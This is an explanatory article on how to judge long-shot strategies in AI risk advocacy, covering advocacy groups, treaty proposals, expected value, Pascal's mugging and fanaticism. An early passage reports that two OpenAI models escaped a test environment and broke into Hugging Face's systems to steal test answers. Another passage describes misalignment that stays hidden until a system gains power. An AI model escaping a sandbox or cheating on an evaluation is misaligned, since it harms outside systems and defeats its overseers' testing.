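# Long-shot strategies in AI risk advocacy and how to judge when one is worth trying

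## What counts as a long shot in AI risk advocacy

AI risk advocacy is work to persuade the public, governments or companies to act against catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is routine, such as briefing legislators and drafting policy papers. Some of it is more unusual, and people worried about the same risks disagree sharply about whether it is worth doing.

A long shot, or moonshot, is a plan that will probably fail but would have a very large effect if it worked. Judging one means comparing it with the safer option, the dependable alternative that the same people could pursue with the same time and money. For that comparison, it helps to know first what the advocates are trying to prevent, and how.

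### The danger, the advocates and their demands

The central fear is that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and that this could end in human extinction. This fear combines two risks, which Nolan (2026) explains for general readers in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems take over designing and training their own successors, and each generation may build the next one faster than people could. Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more power to act. Together, these could produce superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at practically every mental task, with goals that nobody chose and too quickly for people to correct them. A marcher in London in late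 2026, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, feared that such a system could "extinguish human life in its quest to attain further power".

An incident in July 2026 made this easier to imagine. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Cheating on a test is far from a bid for power, but it was still harmful behaviour that OpenAI had neither asked for nor prevented.

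Estimates of the danger differ widely. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with its writer's own estimate of a 2.76% chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years, and notes that experts commonly give 10%, 20% or even 50% over a few decades. In September 2026, campaigners took a warning from an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, to the British prime minister's door, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). All of these numbers are personal judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count.

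The advocates fall roughly into four camps, though people move between them.

- Policy groups work inside institutions. ControlAI briefs politicians, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, drafts proposals for governments.
- Public campaigners try to organise voters. The largest such effort is probably PauseAI, which has an organised presence in more than 15 countries and has run on about $600,000 since 2023, as its leaders da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, report in an appeal for funds.
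- Protest groups want to be harder to ignore. Stop AI grew out of a wish to use civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow, as Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, recounts. Stop The AI Race drew about 150 people in San Francisco in November 2026 and staged rallies in some 20 other cities the same day, according to TVN's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.
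- Employees of AI companies form the newest camp. More than 1,200 of them signed a joint statement in July 2026, among them Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

Groups from outside the field sometimes join AI risk advocates. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a congress of Christian leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did ControlAI and PauseAI.

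Their demands run from mild to drastic. The employees made the mildest one, that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs to. Nolan quotes a policy expert who had spoken to many signatories and found that they did not want a pause now. Mandatory rules go a step further. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin lists several that might win very large majorities in Congress, including protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a duty to report incidents.

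PauseAI asks for a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, which a binding treaty would eventually secure. MIRI has written the most detailed draft of such a treaty. Its *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement that the United States and China would make first and other countries would join later, following the pattern of nuclear non-proliferation agreements. The two governments would monitor any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and forbid any above 10²⁴. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵, so the limit would be well below the computation used to train systems then in use. Inspectors would watch the chip supply chain and every sizeable cluster of AI chips, and as a last resort signatories could use narrowly targeted force against a facility that was building superintelligence.

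Not everyone who takes the risk seriously wants this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He would develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His conclusion relies on a person-affecting stance, which roughly means that he counts effects on people who already exist but not the loss of people who would never be born. Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives future generations about equal weight, and on that assumption the risk of extinction far outweighs the cost of waiting a few decades. If Bostrom is right, some of the biggest successes that long-shot advocates hope for would be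 worth much less than they think, or would do harm.

### Three features of a long shot

The first feature of a long shot is that it will probably fail. The drafters of MIRI's proposed treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI argues that political will often appears suddenly, and that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could supply it. It also sketches a gradual route that begins with the United States and China jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. These routes make success easier to picture, but not likely on any particular date, so an advocate who starts work today has to plan for failure.

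There is no agreed cut-off for "probably". A plan with a 40% chance of success will probably fail, but few people worry much about whether to try it. People argue about plans with chances of a few percent or far less.

A long shot also needs a payoff that is large relative to the safer option's. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments put it into force today. Advocates have very few other options with a claimed payoff that large.

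Finally, a long shot departs from what the field normally does. For most of the field's history, its people took safety jobs at AI companies or worked in government or at think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes as an "inside game." Confrontation is still rare. Several groups, including PauseAI, forbid members to break the law, and Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

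Unlike the other features, being unusual makes a plan neither better nor worse. It belongs in the definition because unusual plans are harder to judge from past results. Someone who takes a policy job can look at what a hundred earlier policy staff achieved, but someone who tries a thing nobody in the field has tried has no such record, and fewer colleagues who can spot the flaw in the plan. A plan can also stop being unusual, as street protests against AI did between 2023 and the end of 2026, when several groups were running them regularly.

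A 2026 picnic has all three features. The community organiser Dony Christie invited people to a park between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. He told a reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that he hoped staff of the two rivals might "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came. One blanket held an advocate of a complete stop, a supporter of heavy regulation and legal liability, and a researcher who thought better cybersecurity would solve much of the problem, which suggests a deal was far off. But a picnic takes only an afternoon, and an agreement between the two companies would be very valuable.

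Other kinds of plan look similar from a distance.

A merely ambitious plan is hard and may well fail, but it uses the field's ordinary methods, and partial success is still worth something. Passing a strong federal AI law in the United States is one example. Supporters need 60 votes in the Senate to get past the filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible. Overriding a presidential veto would then take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be very hard. If the veto holds, the same lobbying can still win smaller provisions that both parties like, while the picnic offers no comparable smaller win.

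A reckless plan is one whose method does serious harm to other people, or probably would, whether or not it achieves its aim. When an ordinary long shot fails, the main loss is the advocate's own time. The clearest example of a reckless plan is the April 2026 attack in which someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI condemned it without reservation, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The attack was unusual and unlikely to stop AI development, so someone who looked only at the three features might class it with the picnic. Harm therefore needs a separate check.

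An unfashionable plan is one that few people choose even though it has a decent chance of success. Writing the text of AI safety bills is an example, and Dickens puts it among his top four ideas because so few people do it. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that the field has three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates. He also points to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it, as a sign that advocates can achieve real wins. If he is right, bill drafting isn't a long shot, though it looks like one to people who judge plans by what their colleagues are doing.

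### Expected value and variance

The main quantities for comparing a long shot with a safer option are expected value and variance. A plan's expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Variance is how widely the possible results spread around the expected value.

Suppose a volunteer group wants constituents to write to their legislator. A stall outside a supermarket brings in 8 letters on a quiet day and 12 on a busy one. Quiet and busy days are equally likely. An online video has a 1 in 100 chance of spreading widely and bringing in 1,000 letters. Otherwise it brings in none.

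- Stall: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 letters
- Video: 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 letters

The expected values are identical. To get the variance, take each result's distance from the average, square it, and weight it by its probability.

- Stall: 0.5 × (8 − 10)² + 0.5 × (12 − 10)² = 4
- Video: 0.01 × (1,000 − 10)² + 0.99 × (0 − 10)² = 9,900

Because variance is in squared units, people usually take its square root, the standard deviation, which is 2 letters for the stall and about 99.5 for the video. The group with the stall can count on roughly ten letters, while the group with the video will almost certainly get none. Even after 100 videos, each with the same independent chance of success, the second group would have more than a one in three chance of still having no letters.

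If a long shot succeeds one time in 100 and is worthless otherwise, success has to be worth 100 times as much as a sure alternative to match its expected value. If it succeeds one time in 10,000, success has to be worth 10,000 times as much.

### A running example

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. No real person or negotiation stands behind it.

An advocate is deciding how to use the next two years. The safer option is a job at a policy organisation, which the advocate believes would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 1,000,000, for example from 10% to 9.9999%. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 8,000 lives in expectation. The 1 in 1,000,000 figure is a belief, since nobody could measure so small a change. It is also an average, because the job will reliably produce briefings and drafts, most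 of which will change nothing, while a few might matter.

The long shot is an attempt to persuade one senior statesperson, someone other governments listen to, to publicly sponsor an international AI treaty. The idea has some basis, since world leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, and pressed for practical solutions. But a speech in favour of restraint commits a leader to far less than sponsoring a treaty does. Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI's position but still asked for more public support, even though she was being asked to do less than sponsor a treaty.

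The plan has all three features. It will probably fail, because several separate things must go right in turn. Its benefit could be very large, because a treaty that worked would lower the risk by far more than one person's policy work would. Policy groups brief politicians every week, but they don't usually commit two years of someone's working life to a single politician. The advocate has no figure for the long shot in the same units as the job's 1 in 1,000,000.

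## The chance that one campaign changes the outcome

To compare the long shot with the job, the advocate has to estimate the long shot's chance of making a difference, which is the probability that the outcome is good because of the plan and would not have been good without it. The job's 1 in 1,000,000 is the same kind of number. The 10% in the example is the probability that a catastrophe happens, not the chance that the plan prevents one.

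### God's coin

People arguing about whether AI risk work is a Pascal's mugging often confuse the chance of an AI catastrophe with the chance that one campaign changes the outcome. A Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to require an absurd sacrifice. Critics say the work has almost no chance of mattering and that only the huge stakes make it look worthwhile. Defenders often answer that the probability of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom), is 5% or 10% or more, which is far from tiny. The philosopher Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks this answer fails and uses a story to explain why.

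Suppose that at the end of time, God will flip a coin that sends everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger says he can make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in a bajillion. He says the coin will settle the fate of 10 bajillion people, so the wallet is cheap by comparison. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. He replies that it can't be one because the probability of hell is 50%, but the chance that giving him your wallet changes the outcome is still at most 1 in a bajillion.

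That reply shouldn't persuade anyone. Hell is a likely outcome, but handing over your wallet prevents it only if the stranger is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, and the chance of both is half of 1 in a bajillion. Someone who defends a career in AI risk by pointing to a high probability of catastrophe is making the same argument as the stranger. They also need to show that they would have a decent chance of averting a likely catastrophe, and there is no reason to grant that automatically. If an asteroid too big to deflect were certain to hit the Earth tomorrow, the risk would be 100%, but nobody could avert it.

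The probability of catastrophe still matters because it limits the chance that any plan averts one. If the risk is 10%, no plan can have more than a 10% chance of averting the catastrophe, and if the risk is 1%, the limit is 1%. How far below the limit a plan falls depends on the plan.

Some readers thought that Thornley was attacking a straw man, since the sceptics they knew doubted people's influence more than they doubted the danger. He replied that the two sides should indeed be arguing about influence. He argues that the outcome is still open and that a chain of influence at most about four steps long connects any of his readers to the presidents and company heads who will shape it. He concludes that one person's chance of changing the outcome is far higher than 1 in a bajillion.

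### How close the decision-makers are

Dodds, Muhamad and Watts (2003), in *An experimental study of search in global social networks*, asked more than 60,000 e-mail users to try to reach one of 18 strangers in 13 countries by forwarding a message from acquaintance to acquaintance. After correcting for abandoned chains, they estimated a median of five to seven steps. That is a little more than Thornley's four, but people who read about AI safety online probably start closer to AI companies and governments than a typical e-mail user does.

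Short chains of acquaintances between people exist far more often than messages get through them. In the late 1960s, Stanley Milgram asked 296 people to get a message to a stockbroker in Boston, and 20% of them succeeded (Dodds, *The Small-World Phenomenon*, 2011). In later experiments, too, most chains broke before reaching the target (Goel, Muhamad and Watts, *Social Search in “Small-World” Experiments*, 2009). Forwarding a message also takes less effort than arguing for a cause. If each of four people had a 50% chance of passing on the advocate's case with conviction, it would reach the top about 6% of the time.

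Advocates can also skip the chain and ask lawmakers for a meeting. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and that more than 110 UK lawmakers had joined its coalition. E-mailing them is much less effective. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 e-mails from the group's UK subscribers brought in about 5 to 10 parliamentary supporters. These numbers, which come largely from ControlAI's own records, support Thornley's claim that politicians are reachable, but they are weaker evidence that reaching one changes what governments do.

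### Governments, crowds and harm

People who say that AI risk can't be a Pascal's mugging are often arguing about what a government should do, and it is much easier to accept that a government's choice could change the outcome. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. If two governments could bring it into force between them, their decision would have a 1 in 20 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is far too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. A private citizen who wants the same treaty has to persuade the governments first, so their own chance of averting a catastrophe is lower. A person can therefore be convinced that the world should spend more on AI risk and still not know whether to leave a job to work on it.

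Another reply to Thornley is that small contributions can add up. Suppose 10,000 people each take a job like the advocate's safer option and lower the risk by 1 in 1,000,000. If their effects add, together they lower it by a full percentage point, which is 80 million lives in expectation. That reduction would be lost if they all followed a rule of ignoring chances that small. The reply suits policy jobs better than the advocate's long shot, because 10,000 people pursuing the same statesperson would not have 10,000 times one person's chance. Once one of them succeeds, the others can add nothing. Also, no one person can count the group's total as their own effect when deciding what to do, since most of the others will do the same thing either way.

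Attempts to estimate one career's effect tend to start from an assumed total reduction in risk and work back to one person's share. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures this share in microdooms. One microdoom is a 1 in 1,000,000 probability of existential catastrophe, the same amount the advocate expects the job to remove. The simplest model assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that everyone who joins adds the same amount, so each new person averts about 10 microdooms. A second model assumes diminishing returns, and in it the next recruit averts 49 microdooms, because the field was still small and early recruits reduce the risk most. The post calls both models extremely naive, and their totals are assumptions.

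In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) tried to make a deliberately low estimate of a new researcher's impact. He took the risk of catastrophe to be 0.75%, assumed that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of that risk, and counted only 30% of the researcher's work because somebody else might have filled the post. He estimated that the work would do as much good as giving $13.6 million to charities that save a life for about $4,000. That is about 3,400 lives, which is equivalent to a 1 in 26 million chance of saving all 90 billion present and future people he counted as at stake. A member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group Hazem had cited for the 0.75%, then told him that its published figure was 25%. Because the result is proportional to the risk, that correction alone would raise the chance to about 1 in 800,000. Hazem has since warned that other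 inputs are probably wrong too.

Before the correction, his figure and the 49 microdooms differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The advocate's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 for the job falls between them, so it is only a reasonable guess.

All of these estimates also assume that the work helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, commented under Hazem's post that the hard part is making sure one's effect is positive. Even useless work does harm, he wrote, because it takes attention away from better work. In the same discussion, Dickens said he thinks much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. Another commenter pointed to the default settings of a model by Rethink Priorities, which give a small AI project a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. That means about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance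 of hurting. If the good and bad effects were the same size, the bad ones would cancel more than two-fifths of the expected benefit.

The advocate has to subtract the probability that the plan causes a catastrophe from the probability that it averts one. The result would not include some harms to other advocates.

### Small chances that people already act on

Even when the estimate is sound, a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000 can seem too small to spend two years on. Lewis (2023) argues in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that people routinely act on chances like these and regard it as ordinary prudence.

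His main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, which he converts to a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 on a typical flight. Fatal crashes from engine failure are rarer still. The most recent ones he could find happened in the 1990s, and he treats 1 in a million flights as a comfortable upper limit for how often they happen. Airlines prepare for engine failure anyway. Their aircraft can fly and land on the remaining engine, their pilots rehearse failures in simulators, and before each take-off the crew plans what to do if an engine stops. The chance that any one of these briefings saves an aircraft is tiny, since a pilot who skipped it would almost certainly land safely, but passengers still want crews to do it.

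Voting is similar. Lewis cites estimates that the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters. In an election with well over 10 million voters, that is less than 1 in a million, yet people who vote for the good of the whole country don't seem irrational, because the result affects everyone in it. Asteroids are a more extreme case. Lewis puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid hitting Earth at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that somebody is watching for them.

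He concludes that a chance of 1 in a million or better should not count as a Pascal's mugging. He thinks even that threshold may be too strict, because the size of a chance depends on how finely one divides the activity. He roughly estimates that crossing a road in Britain without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who did this once a day for 60 years would have about a 1 in 6 chance of being seriously injured. If people dismissed every chance that small, they could justify not looking at each crossing, and so never look. An advocate could likewise justify skipping each meeting and phone call in a long-shot campaign.

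Lewis allows that some of these precautions may be excessive, and that airlines, for example, may spend too much on safety. If so, he says, it is because the costs outweigh the expected benefits, calculated in the usual way. He leaves open whether much smaller chances, such as 1 in 10⁶⁰, call for different rules, and philosophers disagree about that.

Lewis's examples draw on data that advocates lack. Engineers have observed engines over millions of flights, but nobody has counted the treaties that began with a stranger's approach to a statesperson. Several readers of his post raised this problem. One said he worried about combining a tiny probability with very high uncertainty, as when he multiplies five guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of ten. If all five were ten times too high, the product would be 100,000 times too high. Lewis's answer was to shrink a shaky estimate, by orders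 of magnitude if necessary, and then act on whatever number remains. That seems right to me as a rule, but the hard part is deciding how much to shrink the estimate.

### Breaking the plan into steps

Nobody can look up the chance that a long-shot campaign will succeed, so the usual method is to split the plan into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. The multiplication is valid as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For three steps A, B and C, the chance that all succeed is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both A and B.

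The advocate's plan breaks down like this:

- The advocate gets a serious hearing from the statesperson: 10%.
- Having heard the case, the statesperson agrees to sponsor a treaty in public: 10%.
- A treaty follows that would not have come otherwise: 20%.
- The treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, a cut of 5 percentage points.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the job's 1 in 1,000,000. The expected number of lives saved is 800,000 for the campaign and 8,000 for the job.

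The first three numbers multiply to 1 in 500, which is the chance that the advocate brings about a treaty at all. The remaining factor of 5% is the chance that a treaty, once achieved, prevents a catastrophe. In 90 of every 100 possible futures there would have been no catastrophe anyway, and in 5 it happens despite the treaty. The two years therefore have a 99.8% chance of producing no treaty, but the plan still comes out far ahead in the calculation.

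The 20% is the difference between two chances, because the third step counts only a treaty "that would not have come otherwise." For example, a treaty might have a 30% chance with this sponsor and a 10% chance without one. An advocate who wrote down 30% would count treaties that were coming anyway and overstate the plan's value by half.

This first estimate is also generous because it leaves out the chance of doing harm. A clumsy approach could put the statesperson off the idea, or tie the treaty to a campaigner whom other governments distrust. If the campaign had a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in ways like these, the net figure would drop to 1 in 12,500.

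### Too few steps, or too many

Leaving out a necessary step makes an estimate too high. The advocate's 20% is supposed to cover a sponsor staying influential long enough to matter, the United States and China both signing the treaty, and their governments putting it into force and complying with it. If the advocate was considering only the signing, and half of such treaties never took effect, the correct estimate would be 1 in 20,000, and it would halve again for each other omitted step that fails half the time.

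The opposite mistake is to list so many steps, each with a middling probability, that almost anything looks impossible. Yudkowsky named this mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

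Yudkowsky finds three errors behind estimates like this. People judge later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones succeeded. They treat a step as required when the outcome could happen without it. Silver, for example, listed a contested convention as the final stage, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. People are also reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95%, so each extra step lowers the final estimate. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an extreme example, in which a claim whose correct probability is 90% is split into 24 parts. Someone who gives each part a cautious-sounding 95% ends up at 29%. Reaching 90% would require giving each part about 99.6%.

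The same thing can happen to the long-shot estimate. Suppose a sceptic replaced the advocate's third step, which had a 20% chance, with six stages of treaty-making and gave each one a 50% chance. The chance of completing that step would fall to about 1.6%, and the whole estimate would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 128,000, without any new evidence about treaties.

Conditioning is the hardest of these to get right, because the steps of a plan tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to turn out favourable or hostile to a treaty. The statesperson says yes 18% of the time in a favourable climate and 2% in a hostile one, which averages to the advocate's 10%. The chance that sponsorship then produces a treaty that would not have happened otherwise is 22% in a favourable climate and 2% in a hostile one. The climate is favourable in 90% of the cases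 where the statesperson says yes, so the right figure for the third step is 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 2%, or 20%. An advocate who estimated that step from today's politics would use the plain average of 12% and undervalue the plan by 40%.

Conditioning can also lower an estimate. If the statesperson agrees easily, a treaty may already have been on its way, in which case the advocate has added less.

Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned in stages, but he goes too far in advising others not to. A reply to *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that the multiplication rule is true, and that the real faults are including optional steps and conditioning poorly. A former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its best forecasters routinely broke questions into stages. Advocates have no better method, since a single guess at the whole plan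 would involve the same uncertainties but leave nobody able to check them.

Claiming to have conditioned properly doesn't show that an estimate is sound, though. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities to get a 2.6% chance of extinction or lasting loss of control from misaligned AI: 90% that people build superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and 80% that it can then defeat humanity. He knew of the fallacy and said he had conditioned each stage on the ones before. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the blogger had still kept his numbers too close to the middle and had missed other ways for things to go wrong. One of these is people misusing AI that does what they want, which the blogger himself gave an 8% chance, about three times his figure for misalignment.

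Counting alternative routes to success can also mislead, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Someone who wants a plan to look likely to work can keep adding routes. The statesperson might introduce the advocate to a colleague, or mention the treaty in a speech that another leader hears, and each route seems to have a few percent chance of working. Ten independent routes at 5% each give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, but if the true figure for each is 1%, the chance is less than 10%.

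## Whether very small chances should count at all

Lewis's examples from flying and voting support acting on chances of about 1 in a million, but he left open whether much smaller chances call for different rules. This matters to advocates because a large enough payoff makes an expected value calculation favour a plan however unlikely it is to work, and at some point most people stop trusting the calculation.

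### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) describes the best-known case of this kind. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

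The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky noticed that a standard way of assigning probabilities does not make the threat unlikely enough to offset its stakes. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a claim becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. A short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so naming that number raises the stakes enormously but hardly lowers the probability of the threat. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such calculations would obey the stranger, while a person would dismiss the threat. He had no solution, and wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

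*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the case as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, which would be a good deal at those odds. Pascal replies that he finds the larger promise much less believable because he doubts the man has 20,000 livres. The larger offer is a bad deal if the chance of repayment is below 1 in 2,000.

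The mugger then changes his story, claiming to have magic powers and offering extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has such powers and would use them to keep any promise, however large. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That gives Pascal an expected 100 happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day, so he hands it over.

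When the mugger offered money, Pascal lowered the probability as the promised amount grew. His mistake came when the mugger offered magic and he named a single probability that covered every promise. The mugger could then pick whatever number made the deal attractive. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objected to Pascal's earlier reasoning. The case is absurd because the mugger can raise the payoff just by naming a bigger number, while the probability stays the same. Evidence about the world then has almost no influence on whether the deal looks worth taking.

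The advocate's campaign is different because its payoff is limited to the roughly 8 billion people alive, a figure the advocate did not choose, and because evidence can change each of its probabilities. If the statesperson's office declines three meetings, the advocate should lower the 10% estimate for getting a serious hearing.

If we try to defeat every mugger by making the probability of a claim shrink as fast as its payoff grows, we end up more certain than anyone should be, as Yudkowsky shows in *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose a stranger offers to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives for five dollars. Under this rule, his claim is so improbable that you should go on disbelieving him even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears.

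### Fifty thousand small trades

Another response is to adopt a general principle against giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) use a story to show that this principle has serious drawbacks.

Suppose you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers in the same pattern. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by a tenth of a percent.

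| Swaps accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

No single swap looks like a mistake, but together they trade a certain year of life for almost certain death that day. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing risky options has at least one of three unattractive properties.

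- It is reckless. For any sure good and any probability, however tiny, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Someone who reasons this way takes all 50,000 swaps.
- It is timid. At some point even an unlimited increase in the payoff cannot make up for a tiny fall in its probability. Someone who reasons this way turns down one of the swaps.
- It is non-transitive. Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

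They set non-transitivity aside and concentrate on the other two. An example shows why timidity is less sensible than it looks. Suppose a timid person thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. In a raffle with a 10% chance of winning, a machine saves 1,000 people if the right ticket comes up. Someone then improves the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. That is plainly better. A second improvement lets it save 100,000, or 998 when it malfunctions. After 1,000 such improvements, a malfunction saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. Every change made things better, so the final machine must be better than the first, but the timid person has to deny this.

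One problem with recklessness is that anyone who accepts it must also prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good, however certain.

### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for a slightly stronger form of recklessness. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that, for any certain good and any probability, however small, a large enough good at that probability is better. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into an exotic form of computing, with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson's intuition favours preventing the death, but he defends funding the research because he thinks every way of avoiding this conclusion is worse.

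He argues for fanaticism from weaker premises than the claim that expected value is the right standard, so people who reject that claim still have to answer him. He assumes totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains, with no upper limit. He also assumes that "better than" is transitive. He builds several arguments on these assumptions.

One of Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism uses a chain of trades. It assumes that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some slight reduction in its probability, a premise he calls Minimal Tradeoffs. If that is true at every step, and "better than" is transitive, the trades can continue until the probability is as small as one likes, and fanaticism follows. Wilkinson admits that some readers will find it easier to give up Minimal Tradeoffs than to accept the conclusion.

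He poses a dilemma for people who would ignore very small chances. Scale Independence is the principle that multiplying every payoff in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. Someone might think that no payoff at odds of 1 in a million is better than saving 100 lives for certain. They must then decide whether some payoff at those odds, such as saving a billion lives, would be better than saving one life for certain.

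- If the answer is yes, multiply everything by 100. The choice is now between a 1 in a million chance of saving 100 billion lives and the certainty of saving 100. This person must reverse the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure.
- If the answer is no for one life and for every smaller good, then somewhere between 1 in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, with a strange property. No payoff at the lower one, however large, is better than even the most trivial good at the higher one.

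Wilkinson's last arguments concern events that nobody can now affect. If extra lives matter less once the world already contains a lot of value, which is a natural way to cap payoffs, then whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much value the rest of history holds. A donor choosing between two charities might need to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same difficulty with distant galaxies. Wilkinson argues that people who avoid this problem and still reject fanaticism must often refuse to rank two options even when they know how they would rank them if they learned more.

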